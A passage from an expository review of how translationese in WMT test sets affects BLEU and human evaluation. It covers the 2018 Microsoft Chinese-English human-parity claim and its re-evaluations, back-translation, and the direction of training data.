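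Their results with an even mixture also show how much content affects BLEU. For German and English, the speeches first given in English scored higher in both directions, even though they were target-original in one and source-original in the other. French speeches also scored higher in both directions when the other language was German or Spanish. WMT's news sets show the same pattern. Graham and colleagues found that from 2015 to 2018, BLEU was on average 10.0 points higher on the target-original half for German to English, but 6.3 points lower for English to German. In both cases, the stories first written in English scored higher. Across all the directions they studied, neither half consistently had the higher BLEU score.

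Ni and colleagues then used a method from causal inference to separate the direction of the training data from its content. They compared systems trained on source-original pairs (M = 1) with systems trained on target-original pairs (M = 0), while holding constant a set of other factors Z, namely sentence length and content:

Effect = E_z[S | M = 1, Z = z] − E_z[S | M = 0, Z = z]

Here S is the BLEU score, and E_z is the average over the values of Z. To hold Z constant, they matched each training sentence in one corpus with a similar sentence in the other. The longer sentence could be at most 1.1 times as long as the shorter, and a neural model of sentence similarity had to score the two as close in meaning. They trained new systems on the matched sentences and averaged each system's BLEU over the two halves of the test.

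The effect ranged from −3.6 points for German to French to +12.3 for Spanish to English. The +12.3 is an outlier, since the next largest effect was 5.8. Source-original training data was better in six of ten directions and worse in four. The direction of the training data therefore matters in its own right, but these results don't show a consistent effect.

The study by Ni and colleagues uses causal methods but does not settle whether target-original test sentences are easier. They matched the training sentences but not the two halves of the test, so the halves still differed in content. They also used no human ratings, and they trained their systems on only 92,000 to 248,000 sentence pairs, while Edunov and colleagues used at least five million. The results of Ni and colleagues do show that a higher BLEU score on target-original sentences does not reliably indicate an easier test, because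 the training data can produce or reverse the difference.

### Why weaker systems and harder directions show larger gaps

Zhang and Toral expected the gap between the top score on the full test set and the top score on its source-original half to depend on either the quality of the systems or the distance between the languages. Across the 14 translation directions of 2018, directions with higher top scores on the source-original half had smaller gaps, with a correlation above 0.75 in magnitude. They also measured each language's similarity to English using 87 features of grammar and family history, and found no significant link between similarity and the gap.

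The likely explanation is that a strong system can translate both plain and tangled sentences, while a weak system can translate only the plain ones. A system near the top of the scale also has little room to improve. Ratings of three translations of the same Chinese sentences fit this explanation. Toral and colleagues analyzed these ratings, which were behind a disputed 2018 claim of human parity. They found that moving from source-original to target-original sentences raised the score of Google's production system by more than ten points, that of a stronger Microsoft system by more than six, and that of the human translation only very slightly.

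The experiment by Edunov and colleagues gives further support because it kept the content fixed. They compared a baseline with a stronger system that had extra training data made by back-translation (machine-translating natural target-language text into the source language). Switching to a translated source helped the baseline more than the stronger system in every translation direction. For English to Russian, the baseline gained 0.49 points and the stronger system gained 0.34.

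However, the correlation that Zhang and Toral found probably overstates the pattern. The score on the source-original half is part of both quantities being compared. If that half contains hard stories or gets harsh ratings, the score falls and the gap grows, which produces a correlation even if system quality has no effect on the gap. The pattern is also less regular within a single contest. In the 2017 Chinese-to-English contest, the University of Edinburgh's system, which ranked near the top, scored 6.6 points higher on the target-original half, while a commercial system near the bottom scored 0.8 points lower on that half.

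Gaps are larger on average for translation out of English (10.8 points in the data of Graham and colleagues, against 4.8 into English), and these were often the harder directions, with lower scores. But the stories may also contribute. If the local stories were easier than the English ones, the gap would shrink for translation into English and grow for translation out of it. Graham and colleagues found that sentences first written in the other languages, apart from Latvian, tended to be shorter than sentences translated into them from English. Differences in translation quality and in story content would produce the same pattern, so the published scores cannot separate them.

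The best current systems are far stronger than those of 2018, and *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* describes recent ones as close to perfect on existing benchmarks. If the pattern holds, the advantage from a translated source should now be small for major languages and larger for languages with little training data. WMT's main test can no longer be used to check this because it has no source text translated from the target language.

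### What follows for scores and for rankings

When half of a test set is source-original and half is translated source text, the overall score is roughly the average of the two halves, so it exceeds the source-original score by about half the gap between them. For English to Latvian, that is around nine points. This distorts comparisons between translation directions most, because the gap varies so much from one direction to another. In 2018, the leading systems for English to Russian and Czech to English scored almost the same on the full sets, at 72.0 and 71.8. On source-original sentences, the leading scores were 64.6 and 70.2, a difference of more than five points. Different raters judged the two directions, so even these scores are only loosely comparable.

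Translated source text affects rankings less than scores, because the systems in a contest usually all gain from it. The five systems in the 2018 English-to-Czech contest scored between 13.8 and 19.6 points higher on the target-original half, and their order was the same on both halves.

Zhang and Toral measured the agreement between the full-set ranking and the source-original ranking with Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, the formula is

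τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings and D is the number in opposite order. In the 2017 Chinese-to-English contest, 16 systems make 120 pairs. The rankings that Zhang and Toral print reverse eight of them, so τ is (112 − 8) / 120, or 0.87. The system that moved from third place to first had already shared a cluster with the two it overtook.

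They also calculated τ counting only moves between clusters, and it was at least 0.72 in 33 of the 34 contests. The exception was Russian to English in 2016, at 0.56, where a rule-based system from the company PROMT rose from fifth place to a shared first. Unlike most systems, it scored higher on source-original sentences. This may be because rule-based systems rely on hand-written rules and dictionaries, so they would benefit less from a match between test sentences and parallel training data.

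When Zhang and Toral ignored clusters, they reported much lower values, including 0.30 for English to Finnish in 2018 and 0.35 for German to English in 2017. These values need caution because their table gives 0.63 instead of 0.87 for the Chinese-to-English contest above. It also gives 0.45 for English to Czech in 2017, although their printed rankings reverse only three of 91 pairs, which implies 0.93.

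Graham and colleagues made a stricter comparison of the two halves with each other, so that no rating counted on both sides. In 24 of 28 contests in 2017 and 2018, the human scores on the two halves had a Pearson correlation above 0.93 (1 is a perfect positive linear relationship). The lowest was 0.70, for Turkish to English in 2018. The halves would disagree somewhat even if direction had no effect, because each has only about half the ratings and closely matched systems can swap places by chance. Neither study reports how much the rankings would change under a random split.

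BLEU rankings agreed less well. The correlation between the halves was below 0.7 in six of the 48 contests from 2015 to 2018. The lowest was 0.106, again for Turkish to English in 2018, which had only six systems, so a few unusual scores could have had a large effect. Three of the other five were between Chinese and English and had 11 to 16 systems each, so a small number of systems is not the whole explanation. Graham and colleagues advised leaving target-original sentences out of future tests, citing inaccurate BLEU results in particular.

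## The 2018 claim of human parity in Chinese-English translation

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) based the claim on WMT's 2017 Chinese-English test set, in which half of the Chinese sentences are translations from English. If translated source text helps machines more than it helps human translators, the make-up of the set could have produced the finding of parity. By 2019, three other groups had retested the system on source-original text, and all three found the human translation better.

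### The claim and how Microsoft tested it

The team considered two definitions of human parity. Under the first, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent to a human one. Under the second, which the team adopted, a machine reaches parity if raters' scores for its translations of a test set do not differ significantly from their scores for a human's translations of the same set. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, remark that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence that the two are equal, whereas this definition requires only that a statistical test find no significant difference.

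Hassan and colleagues limited the claim to Chinese-English news and to the particular human translations they used. They also said that parity did not mean the system made no errors. Of 500 sentences from their best system, about 8% contained a wrong word and about 5% were missing a word.

Because WMT's reference contained errors, Microsoft's researchers paid an agency for a new human translation of the whole test set and told the translators not to use online translation engines. In each round, 15 bilingual crowd workers compared Chinese sentences with one English version of each and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. They saw no reference, so an output could not gain by resembling one. The sentences came in random order, so the raters saw no surrounding text.

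The team ran this evaluation three times on one sample of sentences and once on each of three other samples. In the pooled results for the first sample, the best system, Combo-6, averaged 69.0 and the new human translation 68.5, a statistical tie. On each of the other three samples, the human translation had the highest standardised score, but its lead over Microsoft's research systems was never significant.

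### The same ratings split by original language

Graham and colleagues split the published ratings for the first sample by whether the sentence was source-original or target-original. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Version | All 181 sentences | 92 source-original | 89 target-original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combo-6 (Microsoft's best research system) | 69.0 | 64.3 | 73.8 |
| New human translation | 68.5 | 67.1 | 70.0 |
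| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.1 | 64.1 | 70.3 |
| Sogou (best system at WMT 2017) | 62.4 | 56.2 | 68.8 |
| WMT's reference | 62.0 | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| Microsoft's production system | 55.9 | 50.9 | 61.1 |
| Google's production system | 54.1 | 48.5 | 60.0 |

The human translation led Combo-6 by 2.8 points on the source-original sentences and trailed it by 3.8 points on the target-original ones. The published result was a tie because it averaged these opposite gaps. Both scored higher on the target-original sentences, the human translation by 2.9 points and Combo-6 by 9.5.

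Errors in the Chinese text and in the human translations also favoured the machine in the target-original half. Toral and colleagues had a Chinese speaker examine the Chinese text, and most of the sentences had grammatical errors or mistranslated names. Microsoft's human translators worked from this text and added errors of their own. For example, an American article had promised readers "a front-row seat" to the architecture of the Los Angeles Central Library. WMT's translator turned this into Chinese with faulty word order. Microsoft's agency translated the Chinese as "Take a look of the astounding architecture", while the Microsoft system wrote "A sneak peek at the stunning architecture". Toral and colleagues suspected that the agency's version was the work of an inexperienced translator or a poorly corrected machine translation.

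The low score of WMT's reference has a similar explanation. In the target-original half, this reference was the journalists' own English, yet it scored 63.0, below the agency's translation and four of the machine systems. The raters compared it with a Chinese translation, so it lost points wherever the translator had made a mistake.

Toral and colleagues also analysed all of Microsoft's ratings, including those for the other three samples, with a statistical model that accounted for sentence length and differences between raters and between sentences. On source-original sentences, the human translation scored about five points higher than the Microsoft system, just short of significance (p = 0.06). On target-original sentences, the machine was slightly ahead, but not significantly. When they fitted the model to the source-original ratings alone, the human lead became significant. Restricting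 the analysis to source-original sentences was therefore enough to overturn the tie in Microsoft's own ratings.

### Why a tie in a small sample does not show equality

Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings per system for the first sample, but Graham and colleagues found that this figure included quality checks and nine ratings of every translation. Repeated ratings make the score for a sentence more reliable but don't show how the system handles other sentences. The sample had 181 distinct sentences, and only 92 of them were source-original.

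The power of a statistical test is its chance of detecting a real difference. To calculate it, Graham and colleagues expressed the gap between two translators as the probability that a translation by the first scores lower than one by the second. A value of 0.5 means they are equally good. For the new human translation against Combo-5, another of Microsoft's research systems, the value on source-original sentences was 0.435.

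Suppose that the true value is 0.44, so the human translator really is somewhat better. WMT's usual test, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, in effect estimates this probability from the sample and checks how far it is from 0.5. With n sentences for each translator, the standard error of the estimate is approximately

SE = √((2n + 1) / (12n²))

For n = 92, the standard error is 0.043. A difference is significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5, which here means below about 0.416. With a true value of 0.44, the estimate will fall below 0.416 only about 29% of the time. About seven in ten studies of this size would therefore end in a tie, which would count as evidence of human parity under Microsoft's definition even though the human translator was better.

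Graham and colleagues calculated the statistical power at this gap as 0.19 with 55 sentences and 0.82 with 385. Researchers conventionally aim for at least 0.8, so Graham and colleagues set a minimum of about 385 distinct translations for a new evaluation of the Microsoft system.

### Professional raters and whole documents

Toral and colleagues recruited two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers without translation qualifications. The raters worked through 49 news articles in order, 41 of them first written in Chinese (299 sentences) and eight in English (204 sentences). They saw each Chinese sentence with the ones before and after it, and ranked the agency's, Microsoft's and Google's English translations. Toral and colleagues turned the resulting 6,675 pairwise comparisons into scores with TrueSkill, a method that estimates each competitor's strength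 from its wins and losses.

| Ratings included | Human translation | Microsoft system | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-original articles, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Chinese-original articles, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese-original articles, professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Chinese-original articles, other raters | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

The professionals saw a larger gap between the human and machine translations. They also agreed with each other more than the other raters did, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Both values are low, and with only two professionals, the difference could be due to the individuals chosen.

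Läubli and colleagues studied the effect of context. They used only articles first written in Chinese and hired eight professional translators, who chose between the agency's translation and Microsoft's, with ties allowed. Four saw the Chinese and judged which translation expressed its meaning better. The other four saw only the English and judged which was better English. All eight rated single sentences in random order as well as whole articles.

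| Question | Unit | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | No |
| Adequacy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | Yes |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | Yes |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | Yes |

Raters who see only one sentence at a time cannot detect some errors, such as a name that changes between sentences. In one article about an app, the human translator consistently called it "WeChat Move the Car". The Microsoft system, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" within six sentences.

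### Objections to the re-evaluations, and a larger rerun

Graham and colleagues agreed that both re-evaluations were right to drop target-original text and add context, but criticised their methods. Both used relative ranking, which WMT had abandoned, and relied on a few raters who often disagreed. Neither reported statistical power. Graham and colleagues also noted that TrueSkill was designed to rank systems with few judgments, so its results may not match those of a standard significance test.

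Toral and colleagues had defended ranking on the grounds that it lets raters compare versions side by side in context, and that its results at WMT 2016 correlated at 0.92 or more with those of direct assessment. Low statistical power makes a study more likely to miss a real difference, but both re-evaluations found one, so that objection applies mainly to the ties they reported, such as the one for adequacy in single sentences. Small studies that do find a difference may still exaggerate its size.

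Graham and colleagues then ran their own evaluation on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, using only source-original text. Workers rated the sentences of each article in their original order, from 0 to 100, and then rated the article as a whole. The researchers kept only the ratings from workers who passed the quality checks, about half of the 13,214 collected.

| Version | Average for sentences in context | Distinct sentences | Average for whole articles | Distinct articles |
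|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 80.3 | 902 | 78.9 | 114 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 76.6 | 904 | 77.5 | 107 |
| Combo-6 | 76.5 | 863 | 76.0 | 106 |

The human translation was significantly better than the other two on sentences, but no difference was significant on whole articles. In standardised scores, the human lead over Combo-6 was slightly larger for articles (0.13) than for sentences (0.11). It was not significant for articles because the test had only about 110 of them, compared with about 900 sentences. Graham and colleagues concluded that this particular system had not reached parity on this test, but stressed that their result did not show that machine translation in general fell short of human performance.

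### A second human translation

Members of the other two teams combined their results in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* and added a test of how much the choice of human translation matters. They bought a second professional translation of the Chinese-original articles from a different agency, which had it edited by a native English speaker. The editing made the translation less accurate. When translators compared the two human versions of whole articles, they found the first more adequate in 64% of ratings and the second in 27%, with no significant difference in fluency.

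One of the authors, a native speaker of both languages, then marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing which version was which.

| | First human translation | Second human translation | Microsoft system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with at least one error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Sentences with a wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Sentences with missing content | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Sentences with a word-order error | 1 | 4 | 17 |

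The first human translation had errors in significantly fewer sentences than the machine translation. The second, also professional, did not. Someone who had only the second might have concluded that human and machine were about equally accurate. The paper therefore recommends against heavily editing references for fluency. It also recommends using professional raters, evaluating whole documents, rating fluency separately, and testing on text originally written in the source language.

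### How much each factor contributed

Original language has the clearest effect, because the same crowd workers using the same protocol gave opposite results on the two halves of Microsoft's sample. The results differed by 6.6 points, more than enough to account for the tie. Some of that gap probably came from the flawed Chinese and from differences between the stories, so it does not measure translationese alone.

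Original language cannot be the whole explanation, because Läubli and colleagues used only source-original text and still found that translators judging the adequacy of single sentences did not prefer the human translation. However, the evidence for this tie is weak. It rests on 208 ratings by two translators, because the researchers had to discard the sentence ratings of the other two, who had also rated articles containing some of the same sentences. Later comparisons of single sentences also contradict it. Translators found the first human translation more adequate than the second, by 57% to 33%, and the second more adequate than the machine translation, by 47% to 35%. If their judgments were consistent, they should have clearly preferred the first human translation to the machine translation.

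Other evidence supports an effect of context. Läubli and colleagues found that judgments of articles favoured the human translation more than judgments of sentences did, even when both came from the same rater. In WMT's 2018 English-to-Czech evaluation, the best system scored significantly higher than the human reference. The organisers switched to source-original text in 2019 and gave raters document context, and the human translation then scored significantly higher than the same system. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, the human lead in standardised scores was 11–22% when raters judged sentences alone, 24% when they judged sentences in context, and 39% when they judged whole documents. The human lead on sentences alone suggests that the change of source text mattered too, although the articles and the human translation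 were also new that year.

The evidence that the raters' expertise mattered is weaker. The non-professionals in the study by Toral and colleagues also ranked the human translation first, though not significantly. In the larger rerun, crowd workers rated the human translation significantly higher. Professional raters may make a difference easier to detect in a small study, but they were not needed to detect this one.

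Sample size does not bias the ratings toward human or machine translation, but it mattered because Microsoft counted a failure to find a difference as parity. No study varied all four factors at once, so the share of the reversal that each one caused is unknown.

### Human references at WMT 2025

The system Microsoft tested in 2018 is long out of date, and more recent evaluations have avoided most of the problems found in the 2018 evaluation. At WMT 2025, all source texts were originally written in the source language, and raters saw paragraphs in the context of their documents. Professional translators or linguists rated many of the language pairs. Human references still reached the top cluster in six of the 15 pairs: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese into Chinese. Kocmi and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or surpassed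 the human translation in ten pairs.

The evaluation covered English to Chinese but not Chinese to English. The human reference scored 82.1 out of 100 and ranked between 11th and 13th of 19 versions, while the leading system, Algharb, scored 88.4. Neither translated source text nor a lack of context can explain this result. Algharb's lead was significant, so the test was not too weak to find a difference.

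The quality of the references remains a problem. Different agencies translated them for different language pairs, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that WMT's references may not go through the same checks as a sworn or published translation. They asked two language models to score the references without seeing any other human translation. The models gave the English-Russian reference the lowest average score, and human annotators also scored it well below the best systems, at 70.5 against 83.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models gave the second-lowest average to the Icelandic reference, which annotators ranked first by nearly ten points. Automatic scores are therefore not a reliable way to identify weak references.

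Annotators can also misjudge a reference. In the official English-Serbian ranking, the human translation came sixth. A researcher with experience of human translation then re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions, marking both errors and exceptionally idiomatic passages. The idiomatic passages made up about 4% of the human translation, slightly more than in Gemini 2.5 Pro's version. The researcher concluded that the official evaluation might have underrated the human translation, but still found Gemini's version clearly better, with fewer errors.

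A human reference at WMT is one agency's translation, and the second translation of the Chinese articles showed that another agency's work might have fared differently. The ranks therefore show that the best systems now often beat the translations WMT buys, but not that they beat the best human translators.

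## What the source-original and target-original halves each measure

From 2014 to 2018, each WMT news test set had a source-original half and a target-original half, so researchers could compute a separate BLEU score on each. The two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. One appealing explanation is that the source-original score measures adequacy and the target-original score measures fluency. If so, the two automatic scores could stand in for two sets of human ratings.

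Several experiments that collected both BLEU scores and human ratings support only part of this explanation. BLEU on the target-original half tracks fluency fairly well, but BLEU on the source-original half often falls even when people find the translations at least as adequate as before.

### The reasoning behind the split

In the source-original half, the system has to translate a journalist's original writing. The reference is a human translation, which tends to keep the order and phrasing of the source. An output matches it well if it conveys each part of the source conventionally, and a more natural rewording does not raise the score. A high score therefore seems to show that the system conveyed the content.

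In the target-original half, the source text is a translation and tends to be easier, so most systems should understand it. The reference is a journalist's original text. A literal output will share few phrases with it, so a high score seems to show that the system writes the way people write in the target language.

The table gives invented BLEU scores for two systems, one that translates literally and one that rewords freely.

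| System | Source-original half | Target-original half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (literal) | 36 | 30 | 33 |
| B (natural) | 32 | 34 | 33 |

A and B tie on average, but A leads by four points on one half and B leads by four points on the other. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) recommended reporting the halves separately because a single score for the whole set can hide an improvement in how natural the output is.

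Concluding that A is more accurate and B more fluent is a further step, which human raters can test. If a change to a system lowers its BLEU on the source-original half, raters should find its translations of those sentences less adequate. If a change raises BLEU only on the target-original half, raters should find the output more fluent but no more adequate.

### Back-translation

Back-translation is a good test of what the two halves measure because it tends to push their scores apart. For an English-to-German system, it adds training pairs of natural German sentences and their machine translations into English. These pairs resemble the target-original half of a test set.

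Edunov and colleagues measured the effect by adding back-translated data to their baseline systems (226 million sentences for English to German). The table shows how much the extra data changed each system's BLEU score and its average rating from professional translators.

| Direction | BLEU, source-original | Rating, source-original | BLEU, target-original | Rating, target-original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
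| English to German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | +0.09 |

The translators judged how correct and complete each output was, given the source sentence, so their ratings are close to a direct measure of adequacy. On the source-original half, BLEU fell in three of the four directions, but the ratings rose in all four, and by more than on the target-original half. A researcher with only the BLEU scores would have concluded that back-translation helps only when the source text is itself a translation.

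Edunov and colleagues also had extra human translations made, which show whether the source text or the reference produces the split in BLEU. The next table gives the back-translation system's BLEU lead over the baseline for each combination of source and reference. The first two rows use one set of sentences, and the last two use another.

| Source text | Reference | English to German | German to English | English to Russian | Russian to English |
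|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Translated | −1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −2.6 |
| Translated | Translated | −0.5 | −1.3 | +1.2 | −2.3 |
| Translated | Natural | +7.6 | +5.7 | +10.1 | +8.5 |
| Translated | Translated | +2.3 | −2.4 | +0.9 | −5.7 |

Replacing the natural source text with a translated one hardly changed the comparison, but doing the same to the reference removed most or all of the lead, even though the systems' outputs did not change. The new reference may exaggerate the change, because its translator worked from the same source text as the systems and so probably followed it closely. Even so, the split in BLEU seems to come mainly from the reference.

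The same study also found evidence that back-translation made the output more fluent. Native speakers compared 100 pairs of outputs in each of three directions without seeing the source text. They preferred the back-translation system by 50 to 33 for English to German, 37 to 21 for English to Russian and 28 to 16 for German to English, and called the rest ties. These samples are small, and only the English-to-Russian preference would be significant under a two-sided sign test.

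The researchers then trained a separate language model on each system's German output and measured its perplexity on other German text. On human translations into German, the two models had similar perplexity (36.8 for the back-translation system and 37.2 for the baseline). On natural German, the model trained on the back-translation system's output had much lower perplexity (57.4 against 82.2). That system's output was therefore much closer to natural German, but both outputs were about equally close to translated German, which explains why BLEU against a translated reference barely distinguished the systems.

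The same pattern appeared in WMT's 2018 English-to-German contest. Facebook's entry, which relied on large-scale back-translation, ranked first of 16 systems by BLEU on the target-original half, with 46.1, but only tenth on the source-original half, with 45.8. It ranked sixth on BLEU overall and first with human raters.

Bogoychev and Sennrich added a third kind of system to the comparison, trained with extra data from forward translation. This is the reverse of back-translation, as a machine translates natural source-language text into the target language. They trained French-to-English systems on 35.8 million parallel sentences, alone or with extra back-translated or forward-translated data. The table shows each system's BLEU score, averaged over the test sets of 2008 to 2013, and its ratings from 1 to 5 on a sample of the same sentences.

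| System | Half | BLEU | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Source-original | 37.3 | 4.18 | 3.87 |
| Back-translation | Source-original | 36.0 | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| Forward translation | Source-original | 38.0 | 4.10 | 3.60 |
| Baseline | Target-original | 35.2 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Back-translation | Target-original | 39.5 | 4.14 | 4.10 |
| Forward translation | Target-original | 33.6 | 3.98 | 3.70 |

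On the source-original half, forward translation had the highest BLEU score but the lowest fluency and adequacy, although the differences in adequacy were not significant. BLEU was therefore a poor measure of either on this half. On the target-original half, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as the human ratings of both fluency and adequacy, so it could not show which had improved.

Back-translation does not always lower BLEU on the source-original half. When the same researchers trained Estonian-to-English systems on only 0.9 million parallel sentences, the better of their two back-translation systems gained 2.1 points on the source-original half of the 2018 test and 7.4 on the target-original half. When the baseline is this weak, the extra data probably improves content as well as style.

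### Rewriting the output to sound natural

Back-translation changes what a system learns about both languages, so its effect on wording is hard to isolate. Freitag and colleagues left the translation system unchanged and rewrote its output. They machine-translated 216.5 million German news sentences into English and back, then trained a model to recover the originals from the round-trip versions. The resulting post-editor rewrites any German translation as more natural German, without seeing the English source.

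The table gives average BLEU for English to German over the 2014 to 2017 test sets. The stronger system had back-translated training data.

| System | Source-original half | Target-original half | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.1 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Baseline, post-edited | 29.8 | 33.3 | 31.4 |
| Stronger system | 34.3 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Stronger system, post-edited | 30.7 | 35.7 | 32.9 |

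The baseline's gain of 0.2 points on the full set combined a loss of 3.3 on one half with a gain of 5.6 on the other. Crowd workers then rated the fluency of outputs from 1 to 5 and judged whether each contradicted the source. On the source-original half of the 2016 test, post-editing cut the baseline's BLEU from 38.2 to 32.2, but its fluency rose from 4.49 to 4.59 and the share of outputs judged accurate from 94.4% to 95.0%.

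Freitag and colleagues' description of the post-edited output as consistently more accurate and more fluent holds for the baseline, but three of the eight ratings of the stronger system fell slightly after post-editing. The accuracy question is also narrower than adequacy, since a translation may leave something out without contradicting the source. It is safer to conclude only that BLEU dropped by a large amount on the source-original half with no visible drop in accuracy.

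A post-editor that never sees the source can still correct some errors of meaning. In one example, the English sentence said that attackers beat a victim with a club, and the translation system chose the German word for a social club. The post-editor replaced it with *Schlagstock* (baton) because the rest of the sentence described a beating. This edit improved both fluency and accuracy, which makes it harder to treat each half of a test set as a measure of only one of them.

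Riley and colleagues trained a single system to translate in either a natural or a translation-like style. Most training pairs have no record of their original language, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the target side of a pair was natural text or a translation. They used news articles as natural examples and machine translations of news from the other language as translated ones. They then tagged every training pair whose target side the classifier labeled natural. At test time, they added the tag to a source sentence to request natural output and left it out to request translation-like output.

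The system had not been trained on any natural source sentences paired with natural target text, so it had to combine what it had learned from the tagged and untagged pairs. The table shows the results for English to French. The BLEU scores are averages over the 2014 and 2015 test sets. The adequacy ratings use a six-point scale and cover the source-original half of the 2014 set.

| System | BLEU, source-original | BLEU, target-original | Adequacy, source-original |
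|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no tags | 39.5 | 44.5 | 4.51 |
| Tagged, translation-like output | 40.0 | 42.5 | 4.67 |
| Tagged, natural output | 37.7 | 45.0 | 4.72 |

The same tagged model scored higher on each half when it wrote in the style of that half's reference. Asking it for natural output lowered its score on the source-original half by 2.3 points, but raters found this output significantly more adequate than the ordinary system's. They found no significant difference in adequacy between the tagged model's natural and translation-like outputs. On fluency, they preferred the natural output in 30.7% of comparisons and the translation-like output in 24.2%, and the rest were ties.

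One of the sentences was "Your first 10,000 is tax free." The ordinary system wrote *libre d'impôt*, a word-for-word translation that French documents rarely use. The tagged system wrote *pas imposable* ("not taxable"), but it also changed "your first" to "the first", a small loss of meaning that a fluency rater who could not see the source would miss.

Raters judged only English-to-French translations from the source-original half, and their agreement on fluency was low, with a kappa between 0.16 and 0.24. For English to German, where the system had about five million training pairs instead of 41 million, tagging did not improve BLEU on the combined test set. Asking for natural German lowered the source-original score from 36.3 to 28.3. Nobody rated those outputs, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from style and how much from worse translation.

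Making output more natural can lower its quality. *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) describes work by Ploeger and colleagues from the same year in which choosing the most natural of several candidate translations considerably lowered general translation quality. A fall in BLEU on the source-original half can therefore reflect a real loss of quality or a mismatch of style, and the score alone doesn't show which.

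### The direction of the training data

Researchers knew long before neural systems that the direction of translation affects BLEU. *Automatic Detection of Translated Text and its Impact on Machine Translation* (Kurokawa, Goutte and Isabelle, 2009) used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which record whether each speaker used English or French. It trained statistical systems, then the dominant type, on either all the text or only the part from one original language. These are the BLEU scores for French to English.

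| Training data | Test sentences first spoken in French | Test sentences first spoken in English |
|---|---|---|
| All, 4.5 million pairs | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| First spoken in French, 0.9 million pairs | 36.2 | 30.5 |
| First spoken in English, 3.6 million pairs | 33.7 | 36.8 |

For this direction, the sentences first spoken in French are source-original. A system trained only on source-original pairs matched the full system on source-original test sentences with a fifth of the data. The English-original system did best on the target-original sentences, although it had four times as much data as the French-original one. Ni and colleagues later found much the same pattern in neural experiments, and back-translation fits it too, since it adds a great deal of target-original data.

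In *Adapting Translation Models to Translationese Improves SMT*, Lembersky, Ordan and Wintner (2012) repeated the comparison with equal amounts of data and tested only on source-original sentences. For French to English, a system trained on 250,000 source-original pairs scored 34.35 BLEU, more than the 33.73 of a system trained on 1.5 million target-original pairs. They then added a score for each candidate phrase that was higher when the phrase was more like translated than original text, as measured with two language models. This raised BLEU by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

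The references were translations, so making the output more like translated text could raise BLEU without improving quality. To check, Lembersky and colleagues inspected 200 sentences and reported that the adapted system's output was often more fluent and accurate. Where the ordinary system rendered the French 24-hour clock as "18 hours", the adapted system wrote "6 p.m." This conflicts with Riley and colleagues, whose raters preferred the more natural output. The two groups worked with very different systems. Statistical systems often dropped words or chose the wrong phrase, and staying close to human translations could correct these faults. The inspection was also informal, not a blind rating.

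Translation direction can also change BLEU through the length of the output. Stymne (2017), in *The Effect of Translationese on Tuning for Statistical Machine Translation*, kept the translation model fixed and varied only the tuning set, the small body of text that sets the balance between a system's components. For English to German, tuning on source-original text gave a BLEU score of 21.0 and output as long as the reference. Tuning on target-original text gave 19.5 and output only 0.89 times as long. BLEU multiplies the score of a short output by

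BP = e^(1 − r/c)

where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. For a ratio of 0.89, BP is about 0.88. Without this penalty, the system tuned on target-original text would have scored about 22, more than the other system. Another metric, TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, also favoured the short output.

Stymne had an annotator compare translations of 100 short German-to-English sentences. Source-original tuning, which gave longer output, won 26 times and lost nine, and the rest were ties or identical outputs. The difference was significant, but the sample was small and only one person judged it. The study shows that length alone can cause a gap of a point or two between BLEU scores on the same half.

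### When the split agrees with people

In one case, BLEU on source-original sentences agreed with human judgments of adequacy. *On the Language Coverage Bias for Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2021) sorted the training pairs for six translation directions by predicted original language, then trained one set of systems on the most source-original half and another on the most target-original half. On source-original test sentences, the systems trained on source-original data had higher BLEU scores in every direction, including 27.8 versus 20.6 for Chinese to English.

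Six people compared the two Chinese-to-English systems on 500 sentences. They preferred the source-original system in 37% of cases and the target-original system in 21%. The target-original system tended to leave out names and other important words. One Chinese sentence described hairy crab as the best-known symbol of the town of Bacheng. The source-original system translated it correctly, while the target-original system wrote "It is one of the city's most well-known image spokesmen", which leaves out both the crab and the town's name.

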